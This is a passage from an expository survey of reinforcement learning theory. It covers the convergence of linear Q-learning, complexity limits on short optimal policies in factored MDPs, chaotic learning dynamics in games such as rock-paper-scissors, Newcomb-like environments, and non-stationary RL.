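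One solution is to average the values over the states, weighted by how often the agent visits them, which gives both policies a score of 5. This average always equals the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ, so the discount factor no longer affects how policies rank. Naik and colleagues conclude that in such tasks researchers should maximise the average reward directly.

Another option is to fix a distribution of starting states and compare policies by their expected return from those states, as in the policy gradient theorems. This makes the objective well defined, but in a task that never ends, the comparison depends on starting states that may have little to do with the states the agent visits later.

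### Repairs and what they cost

Melo and colleagues give conditions under which Q-learning with linear features converges. In their theorem, the agent collects data with one fixed policy, and a condition limits the influence of the greedy actions' features relative to those of the actions in the data. They call this condition quite restrictive. When the features of all actions have the same length, it requires γ to be below 1/√2, or about 0.71. The horizon 1/(1 − γ) is then less than 3.5 steps, which rules out most problems that call for planning ahead. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Q-learning may still converge when it isn't met.

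Their theorem for SARSA lets the policy change during learning, as long as it changes smoothly and slowly enough with the parameters. A softmax policy can meet this condition if its temperature, the number by which it divides the Q-values before applying the exponential, is high, but then it barely prefers good actions. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the limit on this preference. With two actions, Q-values between −1 and 1, a temperature of 10 and an extra 10% of random actions, the better action gets a probability of at most about 54%. Smaller rewards also make the condition easier to meet, but mainly by bringing the Q-values closer together, which also makes the policy more random.

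The agent can't start out this way and become greedy later, as it can with a table. As exploration fades, the policy approaches a greedy one, which changes abruptly at the borders, and the theorem no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues drop the limit on how quickly the policy may change, though it still has to change smoothly. Their algorithm also pulls the parameters back whenever the parameters leave a large ball, and they prove only that the parameters approach a smaller region inside that ball.

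Sean Meyn proved in 2024 that the parameters in linear Q-learning stay bounded if the agent mostly follows a softmax policy whose temperature rises in proportion to the size of the parameters once they are large. Doubling all the parameters then leaves the policy unchanged, which avoids abrupt changes in the data. Exploration also has to be rare enough, and the softmax sharp enough, to keep the data close to what the greedy policy would produce. According to Liu and colleagues, who added a rate in 2025, Meyn's result overturned a widespread belief that linear Q-learning might diverge. Baird's counterexample still stands because its learner updates all states equally often, whatever its estimates are.

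But a bounded set can contain very bad policies. In Gopalan and Thoppe's first problem, all three runs stayed bounded, yet the policies they could end up with range in value from 2.58 to −2.38 in the first state. Neither Meyn's theorem nor the 2025 rate guarantees that the agent ends up with a better policy than it started with.

Engineers often stabilise Q-learning with a *target network*, an older copy of the parameters that DQN uses to compute its targets. Kang shows that if the learner fits its estimates fully before each refresh of the copy, the procedure amounts to a series of ordinary regressions. This makes learning steadier but doesn't change its end result, and with off-policy data the estimates can still diverge. In the example with estimates w and 2w, a learner that sees only the first state sets w to 1.98 times its old value at every refresh, so ten refreshes multiply it by about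 926.

Zaiwei Chen, John-Paul Clarke and Siva Theja Maguluri combined a target network with truncation, which caps estimates at the largest possible return. In 2023 they proved that this combination keeps linear Q-learning stable and gives finite-sample guarantees, up to an error that depends on how well the features fit the targets. That error can be large. Suppose we know only that rewards in the two-state example lie between −1 and 1, so that no return can exceed 100. If w starts at 1, w grows until the estimate 2w reaches the cap, then settles at 0.99 × 100 = 99, even though the true value is zero.

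## Problems whose optimal policies have no short description

A learner with shared parameters can find an optimal policy only if it has enough parameters to represent one. A table can represent any policy, but it needs an entry for every state. If 100 yes-or-no variables describe the state, there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, so a table that records which of two actions to take in each state needs about 10³⁰ bits.

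The rules of such a problem may still fit on a page. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2004) gives the example of ten coins and ten actions, where each action tosses one of the coins. This describes the environment completely, but a full table of its transition probabilities has about 10.5 million entries.

A *factored MDP* keeps the description short by listing the state variables and, for each one, how its next value depends on the action and a few of the current variables. If each of 100 variables depends on three current ones and there are two actions, 1,600 probabilities are enough. Liberatore explains the motivation in *The Size of MDP Factored Policies* (2002), saying that a problem someone can describe in English on a single sheet of paper shouldn't take megabytes to describe formally.

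Some factored MDPs also have an optimal policy with a short description, such as "always toss the first coin". Blackwell's theorem guarantees that an optimal policy exists, but not that it has a short description.

### What counts as short

Theorists measure the length of a policy by the size of a *Boolean circuit* that computes it. The circuit takes the bits of the state as input and outputs the bits of the action, and its size is the number of AND, OR and NOT gates it contains. A small circuit can do any calculation that a computer can do quickly, including running a neural network of moderate size. A proof that no small circuit computes a policy therefore rules out all the usual ways of representing it.

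A circuit is "small" here if its size is at most some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. For a description of length 100, the third power allows a million gates, which is more than would fit on a page but far fewer than 10³⁰. The circuit may be different for each problem size, and it only has to exist, however hard it is to find.

A small circuit is also fast, because each gate works only once per decision. If time were unlimited, every factored MDP would have a short optimal policy, consisting of its page of rules and a few lines of instructions to run value iteration and take the best action. But at a billion billion updates per second, a single sweep through 2¹⁰⁰ states would take about 40,000 years. The open question was whether every factored MDP has an optimal policy that is both short and fast.

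### A policy that has to solve logic puzzles

Liberatore answered it with a problem in which the agent has to judge whether logical formulas can be made true. In the first phase, the environment writes a random formula into the state, piece by piece. The formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₄ or x₇", and it is *satisfiable* if some assignment of true and false to its n variables makes every clause true. The agent then declares the formula satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and the environment picks an assignment at random.

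Declaring the formula unsatisfiable always earns a reward of 2. Declaring it satisfiable earns 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the random assignment satisfies the formula and 1 if it doesn't. With ten variables, there are 1,024 assignments and the larger reward is 2,048. If just one assignment satisfies the formula, declaring it satisfiable earns 2,048/1,024 + 1,023/1,024 on average, or almost 3. If none does, it earns only 1. The optimal policy therefore makes the correct declaration for every formula.

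The formula is part of the state, not the rules, so a single MDP covers all formulas with n variables. A small circuit for its optimal policy would solve every satisfiability puzzle of that size. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof of "yes". Satisfiability is *NP-complete*, which means that it is in NP and every question in NP translates into a satisfiability puzzle. If optimal policies always had small circuits, every question in NP would have them too.

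This would have a consequence that complexity theorists consider very unlikely. A question in NP asks whether there is an object with some easily checked property. A harder kind asks whether there is a move such that, for every reply, an easily checked condition holds. Adding further moves and replies gives a sequence of classes called the *polynomial hierarchy*, and most theorists believe each level contains harder problems than the one below. Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that if NP had small circuits, the hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Any question with a hundred alternating moves and replies could then be rephrased as a question with one move and one reply.

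Liberatore's result assumes that the hierarchy doesn't collapse, which nobody has proved. He also shows why such an assumption is hard to avoid. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a moderate amount of time, and PSPACE is the class it can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. If the two classes were equal, every factored MDP with a moderate number of steps would have a short optimal policy, provided that the policy may depend on past states. An unconditional proof that such policies don't always exist would therefore settle whether P and PSPACE differ, a question that has been open for decades.

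### When rough approximations also fail

Liberatore's theorem concerns exactly optimal policies, and in his example a trivial policy is almost as good. With ten variables, the formula has 8,000 random clauses, and a given assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so the formula is almost never satisfiable. Always declaring "unsatisfiable" loses less than 10⁻⁴⁶⁰ on average compared with the optimal policy.

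In 2002, Allender, Arora and colleagues closed this loophole in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*. They constructed a family of factored MDPs and showed that, if some problems in PSPACE have no small circuits, no small circuit computes a policy that achieves even a modest fraction of the optimal return from every state. This assumption is weaker than Liberatore's because PSPACE contains NP.

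Their construction starts from a conversation between two characters, Arthur and Merlin. Arthur has limited computing time. Merlin has unlimited computing power, but Arthur doesn't trust him. Merlin wants to convince Arthur that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and Arthur tests him with randomly chosen challenges. If the answer is yes, Merlin has replies that always convince Arthur. If it is no, Arthur rejects with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ whatever Merlin replies, where n is the length of the question. A theorem from the early 1990s shows that every problem in PSPACE has a conversation of this kind.

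Allender and colleagues turn the conversation into an MDP with the agent in Merlin's role:

- The state is the entire memory of Arthur's computer, with one variable per bit. The question is part of the starting state.
- The actions are 0 and 1, the bits that Merlin can send.
- Each step records Merlin's bit, flips Arthur's coin, or carries out one step of Arthur's calculation.
- The return is 1 if Arthur is convinced at the end and 0 if he isn't.

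The rules are short because, in a simple computer such as a Turing machine, each bit's next value depends on only a few neighbouring bits. The reward depends on a single bit, which records whether Arthur has accepted.

Suppose a small circuit could compute optimal replies for Merlin. Arthur's calculations also fit in a small circuit, so combining the two would give a small circuit that simulates the whole conversation and computes the answer. Every problem in PSPACE would then have small circuits, which contradicts the assumption.

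The argument works even for very poor policies because the optimal return is 1 when the answer is yes and at most 2⁻ⁿ when it is no. Suppose the circuit earns only a thousandth of the optimal return. We can run the conversation 1,000 times and answer yes if Arthur is ever convinced. When the correct answer is yes, the chance that all 1,000 attempts fail is at most 37%, and more repetitions make it as small as we like. When the correct answer is no and n is 100, the chance that even one attempt succeeds is below 10⁻²⁶. A standard technique then removes the coin flips from the circuit.

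The same reasoning works for any fraction that shrinks no faster than the inverse of a fixed power of the problem's size. Under a stronger assumption, Allender and colleagues extend the result to exponentially small fractions. They also note that the questions can be chosen so that every small circuit does badly from a substantial share of the states.

However, the theorem only shows that any given limit on circuit size is too low for infinitely many problem sizes. It doesn't identify a size at which no short policy is optimal, so it doesn't establish whether a particular problem with 100 variables has a short optimal policy.

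### Hard to find or long to write down

A policy can be very hard to find and still be short, so proofs that planning is hard don't show that optimal policies are long. Allender and colleagues compare this with colouring a map in three colours so that no neighbours match. Such a colouring can be extremely hard to find, but it is just a list of colours. Liberatore's more extreme example is the problem of deciding whether a computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can do this for every program, yet each answer is a single bit.

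Such proofs are older than the results about length. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied in 1987 how hard it is to decide whether some policy reaches a given return within a limited number of steps. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues report in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that the two proved this problem P-complete for an MDP whose full table is given. A computer can therefore solve it in time polynomial in the size of the table, but working in parallel probably can't speed it up much. If the agent sees only part of the state, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Bernstein and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists when two or more agents cooperate and each has its own partial view.

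An algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the table is little help for a factored MDP, because the table has 10³⁰ rows. Relative to the size of the short description, the problem is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is moderate. Michael Littman proved in 1997 that it is EXPTIME-complete when the number of steps is infinite, so every algorithm needs more than polynomial time in the worst case. Unlike the theorems about length, this result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

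An agent can avoid storing a long policy by computing each action only when it is needed. But in Liberatore's problem, even choosing between "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" is NP-hard. The agent could instead use the best policy that fits in the available memory. Liberatore shows that deciding whether a policy of a given size reaches a given return is probably easier than the problem without a size limit, but only slightly.

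### Comparing rules, policies and values

Recent papers compare how simply the rules, the optimal policy and the optimal values can be represented. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) starts with a problem whose state is a string of n bits. Each action flips two bits, and the agent earns a reward whenever all bits are zero. Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of ones is odd or even, so the agent can reach the reward only from a state with an even number of ones.

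Computing the optimal value therefore requires knowing whether the number of ones is even. Small circuits with a fixed number of layers can compute the rules, but they cannot compute that parity, by a theorem from the 1980s that relies on no unproven assumption. The optimal policy is easy to compute because it only has to flip two of the ones at each step.

This gap is much narrower than the one in the Arthur and Merlin problem. A small circuit with more layers can find out whether the number of ones is even by going through the bits one at a time. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, note that even neural networks with a fixed number of layers can represent the optimal values in the main family of problems that Zhu and colleagues study. They construct problems with wider gaps:

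| Problem | Rules | Optimal policy | Optimal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up on a formula for 0.5, or try to satisfy it for 1 | Simple | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Evaluate the gates of a given circuit, with a reward if its output is 1 | Simple | Simple | P-complete |

"Simple" means that a small circuit with a fixed number of layers is enough. In the second problem, such a circuit can choose which gate to evaluate next, but predicting the return requires knowing the output of the whole circuit being evaluated. Under standard assumptions, neural networks of moderate size with a fixed number of layers can't represent the entries marked as complete.

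Feng and Zhong suggest a possible hierarchy, with rules the easiest to represent, then policies, then values. A general argument supports placing policies before values. Liberatore pointed out in 2004 that a short value function yields a short policy whenever the possible outcomes of each action can be listed quickly, because the agent can choose its actions by looking one step ahead. He also showed that the converse probably fails. Rules are not always easier to represent than policies, because an environment can have extremely complicated dynamics and still reward the same action everywhere. The policy is then much simpler than the rules.

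Zhu and colleagues also tested the idea on five simulated robots. They trained small neural networks to predict each robot's next state, its reward and its optimal Q-values, and the relative error was consistently largest for the Q-values. But they didn't know the true optimal Q-values, so they used estimates that another algorithm had learned. Some of the difficulty in predicting them may come from irregularities in those estimates. They leave open whether a randomly chosen MDP would show the same gap as their constructed ones.

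### What an optimal policy reveals about its environment

For one kind of random environment, we can say exactly how long the optimal policy is. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider environments with n states, m actions and a known reward for each state, where every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely. They find that the optimal policy gives exactly n · log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

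The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose one of two policies is optimal in some environment. Swapping the effects of their chosen actions in every state where they differ produces an equally likely environment in which the other policy is optimal. All mⁿ policies are therefore equally likely to be optimal, and ties have probability zero, so learning which one is optimal provides n · log₂ m bits of information.

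With 1,000 states and four actions, an optimal policy carries 2,000 bits of information, while specifying the environment takes about four million separate numbers. The policy therefore reveals only a little about its environment. But the policy's complete table is also 2,000 bits long, so no method of encoding policies can average fewer bits than the table. Fewer than one policy in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, even by a program with unlimited running time.

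Optimal policies in these problems have no short description because the environment has none either. If the environment's rules fit on a page, those rules and the instruction to run value iteration determine an optimal policy, so that policy can't contain much more than a page of information. In a factored MDP, the optimal policy may still lack a short description that is also fast to use.

Harwood and colleagues leave near-optimal policies to future work, but almost any policy is near-optimal in a large environment of the kind they study. Each action leads to a random mixture of all the states, so all actions have nearly the same expected reward. With 1,000 states, the expected next reward typically differs from the average by about 3% of the standard deviation of the rewards. With 10³⁰ states, the difference is about 10⁻¹⁵ standard deviations. The exact optimal policy would take at least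 10³⁰ bits to write down, but always choosing the same action would be almost as good.

### Three meanings of "hard to describe"

Calling a policy hard to describe can mean that no short and fast program computes it exactly, that computing it from the rules takes too long, or that nobody can explain in human terms what it does. Allender et al. and Liberatore prove, under unproven assumptions, that some specially constructed problems have no short and fast program for the optimal policy. The completeness results are about how hard it is to compute a policy or an action. None of these theorems is about whether people can explain what a policy does.

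A policy can be easy to describe in one of these ways and hard in another. In Liberatore's problem, the optimal policy is to declare a formula satisfiable exactly when some assignment satisfies it. That rule fits in one sentence, but probably no short and fast program computes it. A neural network with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 billion bits, tiny compared with 10³⁰, but people may be unable to say what rule it follows.

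These theorems show that in some problems no network of feasible size is optimal. They can't show that a trained policy lacks a short description, because any policy that training produces has a description no longer than the network's code and weights. Whether people can understand a trained network's policy is a separate, empirical question.

The theorems concern worst cases, using problems built around logic puzzles and computer memories. Ordinary tasks may have simple optimal policies, much as Laidlaw and colleagues found that many benchmark games are far easier to learn than the exponential bounds suggest. Feng and Zhong defend the relevance of their formula problem by comparing it to driving, where a car may find its destination unreachable and should give up early. The comparison shows that the reward structure is realistic, but not that driving involves hard satisfiability puzzles.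 Some real tasks do involve hard puzzles, however. For example, an agent that could earn money by breaking encryption codes would have to break them to be exactly optimal.

The length of optimal policies also matters less if shorter ones do nearly as well, as in Liberatore's problem and in large random environments. Allender and colleagues show that this isn't true of every factored MDP, since in theirs every short policy falls far below the optimum from some states. The theorems here don't establish how often problems of practical interest have this property.

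## Rock-paper-scissors and other environments that change while the agent learns

The convergence theorems assume a stationary environment, one that never changes. When two learners play against each other, each is part of the other's environment, so each learner's environment changes whenever the other learns.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win has a payoff of 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose both learners use natural policy gradient with a step size of 1 and are given the exact expected payoff of each action against the opponent's current strategy. The game has a single state, so each update multiplies an action's probability by e raised to the power of its expected payoff, then rescales the three probabilities to add up to 1. The first learner starts out more likely to play rock than paper or scissors, and the second starts with equal probabilities.

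| Updates | First learner: rock, paper, scissors (%) | Second learner: rock, paper, scissors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 25, 25 | 33, 33, 33 |
| 3 | 33, 32, 35 | 29, 56, 15 |
| 5 | 12, 37, 51 | 35, 46, 19 |
| 7 | 8, 47, 46 | 46, 21, 33 |
| 9 | 13, 57, 29 | 30, 9, 61 |
| 11 | 50, 27, 23 | 13, 5, 82 |

The second learner moves to paper, which beats rock. Scissors is now the first learner's best action, so the first learner moves to scissors. The second then moves to rock, the first to paper and the second to scissors. After 11 updates the first learner is back where it started, but the second is further from equal probabilities than at any earlier point. Each update improves a learner's results against its opponent's current strategy, but the opponent changes its strategy at the same time.

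A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/3. The swings in the table grow because the steps are large. With infinitely small steps, the swings would neither grow nor shrink, because the product of the six probabilities would stay constant. This product is largest at the equilibrium, where it is 1/729, so learners that start anywhere else would never reach it.

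### Chaos from a small change in the rules

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied learners with infinitely small steps. If x and y are the two players' probabilities and A is the first player's payoff table, the first player's probabilities follow

dx_i/dt = x_i · [(Ay)_i − x·Ay]

The bracket is the advantage of action i. The second player follows the same kind of equation.

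When ties are worth nothing, the players' strategies cycle in regular patterns. Sato and colleagues then changed the scoring so that the first player gains an amount ε from each tie and the second player loses the same amount. The game is still *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss, and its equilibrium is the same. They measured the *Lyapunov exponent*, the rate at which a tiny difference between two starting points grows. A positive value indicates chaos. In the runs below, the first player starts with 50% rock and the second with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors.

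| First player's initial share of paper | ε = 0 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 0 | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 2% | about 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 3% | about 0 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 4% | about 0 | about 0 | 0.012 |
| 5% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

At a rate of 0.049, an error in the starting point grows tenfold in about 47 units of time, and one round of the cycle in the earlier example takes about 11. Each extra decimal place of precision in the starting point therefore extends a forecast by only about four rounds. Sato and colleagues add that regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that nobody can predict which kind will follow from an arbitrary starting point. The equations contain no randomness, so prediction is difficult only because the starting point is not known exactly.

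They also conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach the equilibrium or behave chaotically. If an opponent's learning followed a regular pattern, a player that could extrapolate the pattern would exploit it.

Chaos also occurs in other games. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* reports cycles and chaos among learners whose memory of past payoffs fades. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) analysed games with randomly generated payoffs and many possible actions. They found that the range of learning parameters for which play settles down shrinks to zero as the number of players grows.

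### What averages guarantee

The strategies in the first table never settle, but their averages come close to the equilibrium. Over the 11 rounds before the last update, the first learner averages 25% rock, 39% paper and 36% scissors, and the second averages 34%, 33% and 33%.

The general result uses a version of regret suited to games, defined as how much more per round a player would have earned by always playing the best single action against the same opposing strategies. Suppose two players in a zero-sum game each have a regret of at most r, and the first player earned v per round. Then no fixed action would have earned the first player more than v + r against the second player's average strategy, and no fixed action by the second player would have held the first player's average strategy below v − r. So if both players used their average strategies, neither could gain more than 2r per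 round by switching. Some learning rules make r tend to zero, so their average strategies approach equilibrium.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues point out in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) that such guarantees hold even if play is periodic or chaotic, so they don't describe how the players behave at any given time. This matters to an engineer who deploys the latest strategy rather than the average one. After 11 updates, the second learner's latest strategy loses 0.77 per round to an opponent that always plays rock, while its average strategy loses at most 0.006 per round to any opponent.

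Some algorithms make the strategies themselves converge in zero-sum games. One is optimistic mirror descent, which uses the last two rounds of play instead of only the last one.

In the zero-sum game of Sato and colleagues, players whose learning is chaotic still earn the equilibrium payoff on average in the long run. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025), by contrast, describes many players with largely shared interests who use common resources and learn with fixed step sizes. These players persistently miscoordinate, and their long-run average performance is worse than at equilibrium.

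### No rule finds a Nash equilibrium in every game

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that no rule in a large class of uncoupled learning rules reaches equilibrium in every game. A rule is *uncoupled* if each player's adjustments may depend on its own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoffs. Most learning algorithms are uncoupled, since an agent rarely knows its opponents' payoffs.

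One of their proofs uses three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses each action half the time. If player 1 drifts to choosing one action 52.4% of the time while the others stay at 50%, the players are at the equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which player 3 earns 1.1 instead of 1 for one of the two ways of differing from player 1. A rule that always finds the equilibrium has to keep player 1 at 52.4% in that game. But player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule has to keep player 1 at 52.4% in the original game too.

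By the same argument, no player corrects its own small deviations while the other two are at 50%, so each player's self-correction rate is zero. For small deviations, the growth rates in the different directions add up to the sum of these three rates, which is also zero. The deviations therefore can't shrink in every direction, so the equilibrium isn't stable.

The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules that depend only on the current strategies. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that rules combining random experimentation with some memory can succeed. If a game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, remembering the last two rounds is enough to reach one.

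In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023), Milionis and colleagues consider any learning rule that is deterministic and continuous and never moves players away from a Nash equilibrium. The rule may use everyone's payoffs. They found a two-player game with three actions each in which no such rule converges. Convergence here means that some Lyapunov function falls everywhere except at the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of them.

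The equilibria of this game form a closed loop in the space of possible strategies, and no Lyapunov function can fall everywhere outside that loop. If one did, all strategies would flow into a thin tube around the loop. A continuous flow can't do this because the tube has a hole and the space of strategies doesn't, just as a rubber sheet can't shrink onto its rim without tearing.

Games whose equilibria form a loop are rare. If every equilibrium is an isolated point, a rule that picks one equilibrium and moves every player straight towards it will converge. But this requires finding the equilibrium first, which takes exponential time in the worst case unless P = PPAD. PPAD is a complexity class whose hardest problems include finding a Nash equilibrium, and most theorists doubt that it equals P. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that if every game had a convergent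 rule whose steps were easy to compute, P would equal PPAD.

Settling for approximate equilibria doesn't completely remove the obstacle. In a 2022 paper, Milionis and colleagues found a family of games, not just isolated exceptions, in which no rule can both converge to the approximate equilibria and stay put at each of them. With payoffs between 0 and 1, this holds for approximations in which players could still gain up to about 0.09 by switching strategies. The theorem doesn't cover random rules either. Jumping to random strategies eventually reaches a good approximation, but it takes exponential time.

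Players can reach a weaker kind of equilibrium. If a traffic light sends each driver a private recommendation, the recommendations form a *correlated equilibrium* when no driver can gain by disobeying, given what the others are likely to do. They form a *coarse correlated equilibrium* when no driver can gain by committing to one action before seeing the light. When every player's regret tends to zero, the combinations of actions they have played approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, because no regret means that no fixed action would have done better. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria, which are stricter. The shared history of play can coordinate the players in place of a traffic light.

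Low regret doesn't guarantee a good outcome, though. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both choose action a, 1 each if both choose action b, and nothing otherwise. If both always choose b, each earns half of what they could, but neither has any regret, because a player who switched to a alone would have earned nothing.

### An environment that responds to the policy

A single agent can face a similar problem when people or other programs anticipate its behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. When other drivers don't know how a car will behave, careful driving prevents accidents with little drawback. Once they learn that self-driving cars are always careful, they cut in front of them. In the paper's model, rewards and transition probabilities depend on the agent's policy as well as on its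 state and action.

The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from philosophy. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that contains $1,000. Beforehand, a predictor put $1,000,000 into the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. In Bell and colleagues' version, if the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, the predictor fills it with probability p. Taking only the opaque box earns 10 if it is full and 0 if it is empty. Taking both earns 5 more in either case.

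| Probability of taking one box | Value of one box | Value of both | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The optimal policy always takes one box and earns 10. But under every policy, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one box. Q-learning compares the two actions under its current policy, so it takes both boxes more often, and its average reward falls. The only policy it can converge to earns 5.

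Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a learner becomes greedy in the limit, and its Q-values become accurate whenever its policy converges. Then any policy it converges to must be *ratifiable*, meaning that the policy takes only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows it. Q-learning, SARSA and a close relative of SARSA meet the accuracy condition if the agent explores forever with suitable step sizes and the environment depends continuously on the policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. An agent that stopped exploring early could settle on one box because it would no longer notice that taking both pays more. The endless exploration that the tabular proofs require therefore prevents the agent from settling on the best policy, which is to take one box.

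Bell and colleagues leave policy gradient methods to later work, but the standard formula also fails in this example. The average reward is 5 + 5p, so the true gradient for the one-box parameter is 5p(1 − p). The formula multiplies the action's probability by its advantage, which gives −5p(1 − p). The sign is wrong because the formula leaves out how the predictor responds to a change in p.

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should take one box and about whether rational choices must be ratifiable. "Optimal" here means only that the policy has the highest expected reward.

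An agent can also be unable to reach a ratifiable policy. In the Death in Damascus puzzle, the agent chooses between two cities and earns 10 if it survives, but Death goes to the city he predicts it will choose. Suppose Death knows the agent's probabilities and chooses each city with the same probability as the agent does. The best policy is then to toss a fair coin, which earns 5 on average. Always choosing the same city earns 0. The example shows that Blackwell's guarantee of a deterministic optimal policy does not extend to environments that depend on the policy.

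The fair coin is the only ratifiable policy, and an agent that nearly always takes its highest-valued action can't converge to it. Softmax agents reliably learned the right mix in a similar problem if their temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues built a three-action problem in which softmax learning pushes the agent away from the only ratifiable policy, and they proved that its policy almost surely never converges.

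They suspect that the same happens in rock-paper-scissors when the opponent copies the agent's probabilities and a loss subtracts 10 times as much reward as a win adds. In their experiments, an agent with a small fixed exploration rate kept switching between actions, at longer and longer intervals. Learning the value of whole policies instead of single actions might fix this, though it isn't clear how practical that is.

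### Drift from outside

Prices, weather and machinery change regardless of what the agent does. Including the time in the state makes such a problem formally stationary, as in the example of the robot whose owners plan to scrap it. But if the clock never repeats, the agent visits each state at most once, so it can't try every action there infinitely often.

*Continual reinforcement learning* treats learning as never finished. Researchers judge an agent by the reward it earns while learning, because there may be no final policy to converge to. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) uses the term interchangeably with lifelong and non-stationary reinforcement learning.

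Comparing the agent with the best fixed policy is not enough here. Suppose action x pays 1 and action y pays 0, and the two swap every 1,000 episodes. Any fixed policy earns 0.5 on average in the long run, so an agent that also earns 0.5 has no regret in the usual sense. *Dynamic regret* compares the agent with the best policy for each episode:

Σ_t [V*_t − V_t(π_t)]

Here V*_t is the best achievable value under the rules of episode t, and V_t(π_t) is the value of the agent's policy under the same rules. An agent that earns 0.5 in this example has a dynamic regret of 0.5 per episode.

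No agent can keep up with arbitrary changes, so the guarantees depend on a *variation budget* Δ, the total amount by which the rewards and transition probabilities change over the whole run. Papadimitriou and Peng report that the algorithm of Mao and colleagues from 2021 has a dynamic regret of about

S^(1/3) A^(1/3) Δ^(1/3) H T^(2/3)

after T steps, without logarithms. The average loss per step is then proportional to the cube root of Δ/T, the average change per step. If the total change stays bounded, the average loss tends to zero. If the environment keeps changing at the same speed, the guarantee never gets below a fixed level, and cutting that level to a tenth requires changes that are 1,000 times slower.

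A rough calculation explains the cube root. Suppose a reward drifts by D per step and the agent averages its last W observations. Random noise causes an error of about 1/√W, while outdated observations cause an error of about W · D. For D = 0.001, both errors are about 0.1 when W = 100. In general, the best window is about D^(−2/3) steps long, which leaves an error of about D^(1/3).

The tabular proofs use step sizes such as 1/n, which make the agent average over an ever-longer stretch of past rewards. Suppose action x pays 2 for the first 10,000 tries and nothing afterwards, while y always pays 1. A greedy agent with a step size of 1/n needs another 10,000 tries of x before its estimate falls to 1. With a constant step size of 0.1, seven tries are enough. A constant step size keeps the estimate up to date but leaves noise in it.

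Reducing exploration toward zero fails for a similar reason. If y improves at step 10,000 and the agent tries y with probability 1/n at step n, it has only a 50% chance of trying y by step 20,000. An agent that has to notice changes must keep exploring at a rate that doesn't fall to zero.

The rates above are for tables and get worse as the number of states grows. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under General Function Approximation* (2023) replaces the number of states with a measure of how complex the changing problem is for the chosen class of functions. When the changes are small enough, this measure is the same as it is for a single fixed problem.

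### The cost of a small change

A learner that is told exactly what has changed can still need a lot of computing time to adjust. Papadimitriou and Peng consider an algorithm that must keep its estimate of the optimal value up to date in a tabular problem with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. Each change affects one action in one state and shifts probability from one possible next state to another. They prove that, in the worst case, an update takes time almost proportional to S · A · H on average over a long series of changes. For a million states, ten actions and 100 steps, that product is a billion. The result holds even if the algorithm only must distinguish an optimal value above H/4 from one below H/100.

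By comparison, an algorithm that can sample transitions can estimate the value from scratch in time proportional to SAH³/ε², where ε is the allowed error. As the number of states and actions grows, updating therefore offers almost no advantage over starting again. Papadimitriou and Peng take this as support for existing methods that restart learning once enough change has built up.

The proof assumes the *strong exponential time hypothesis*, roughly, that no algorithm solves all satisfiability puzzles much faster than by trying every assignment. Under this assumption, given two lists of n sets, it takes almost n² steps to find out whether any set in the first contains a set in the second, even when the sets are small. Papadimitriou and Peng encode the first list in the structure of an MDP and present the second list one set at a time, through small changes to the rules. After each round of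 changes, the optimal value shows whether any set in the first list contains the current set. If every update took few enough steps, the whole procedure would take well under n² steps, which the assumption rules out.

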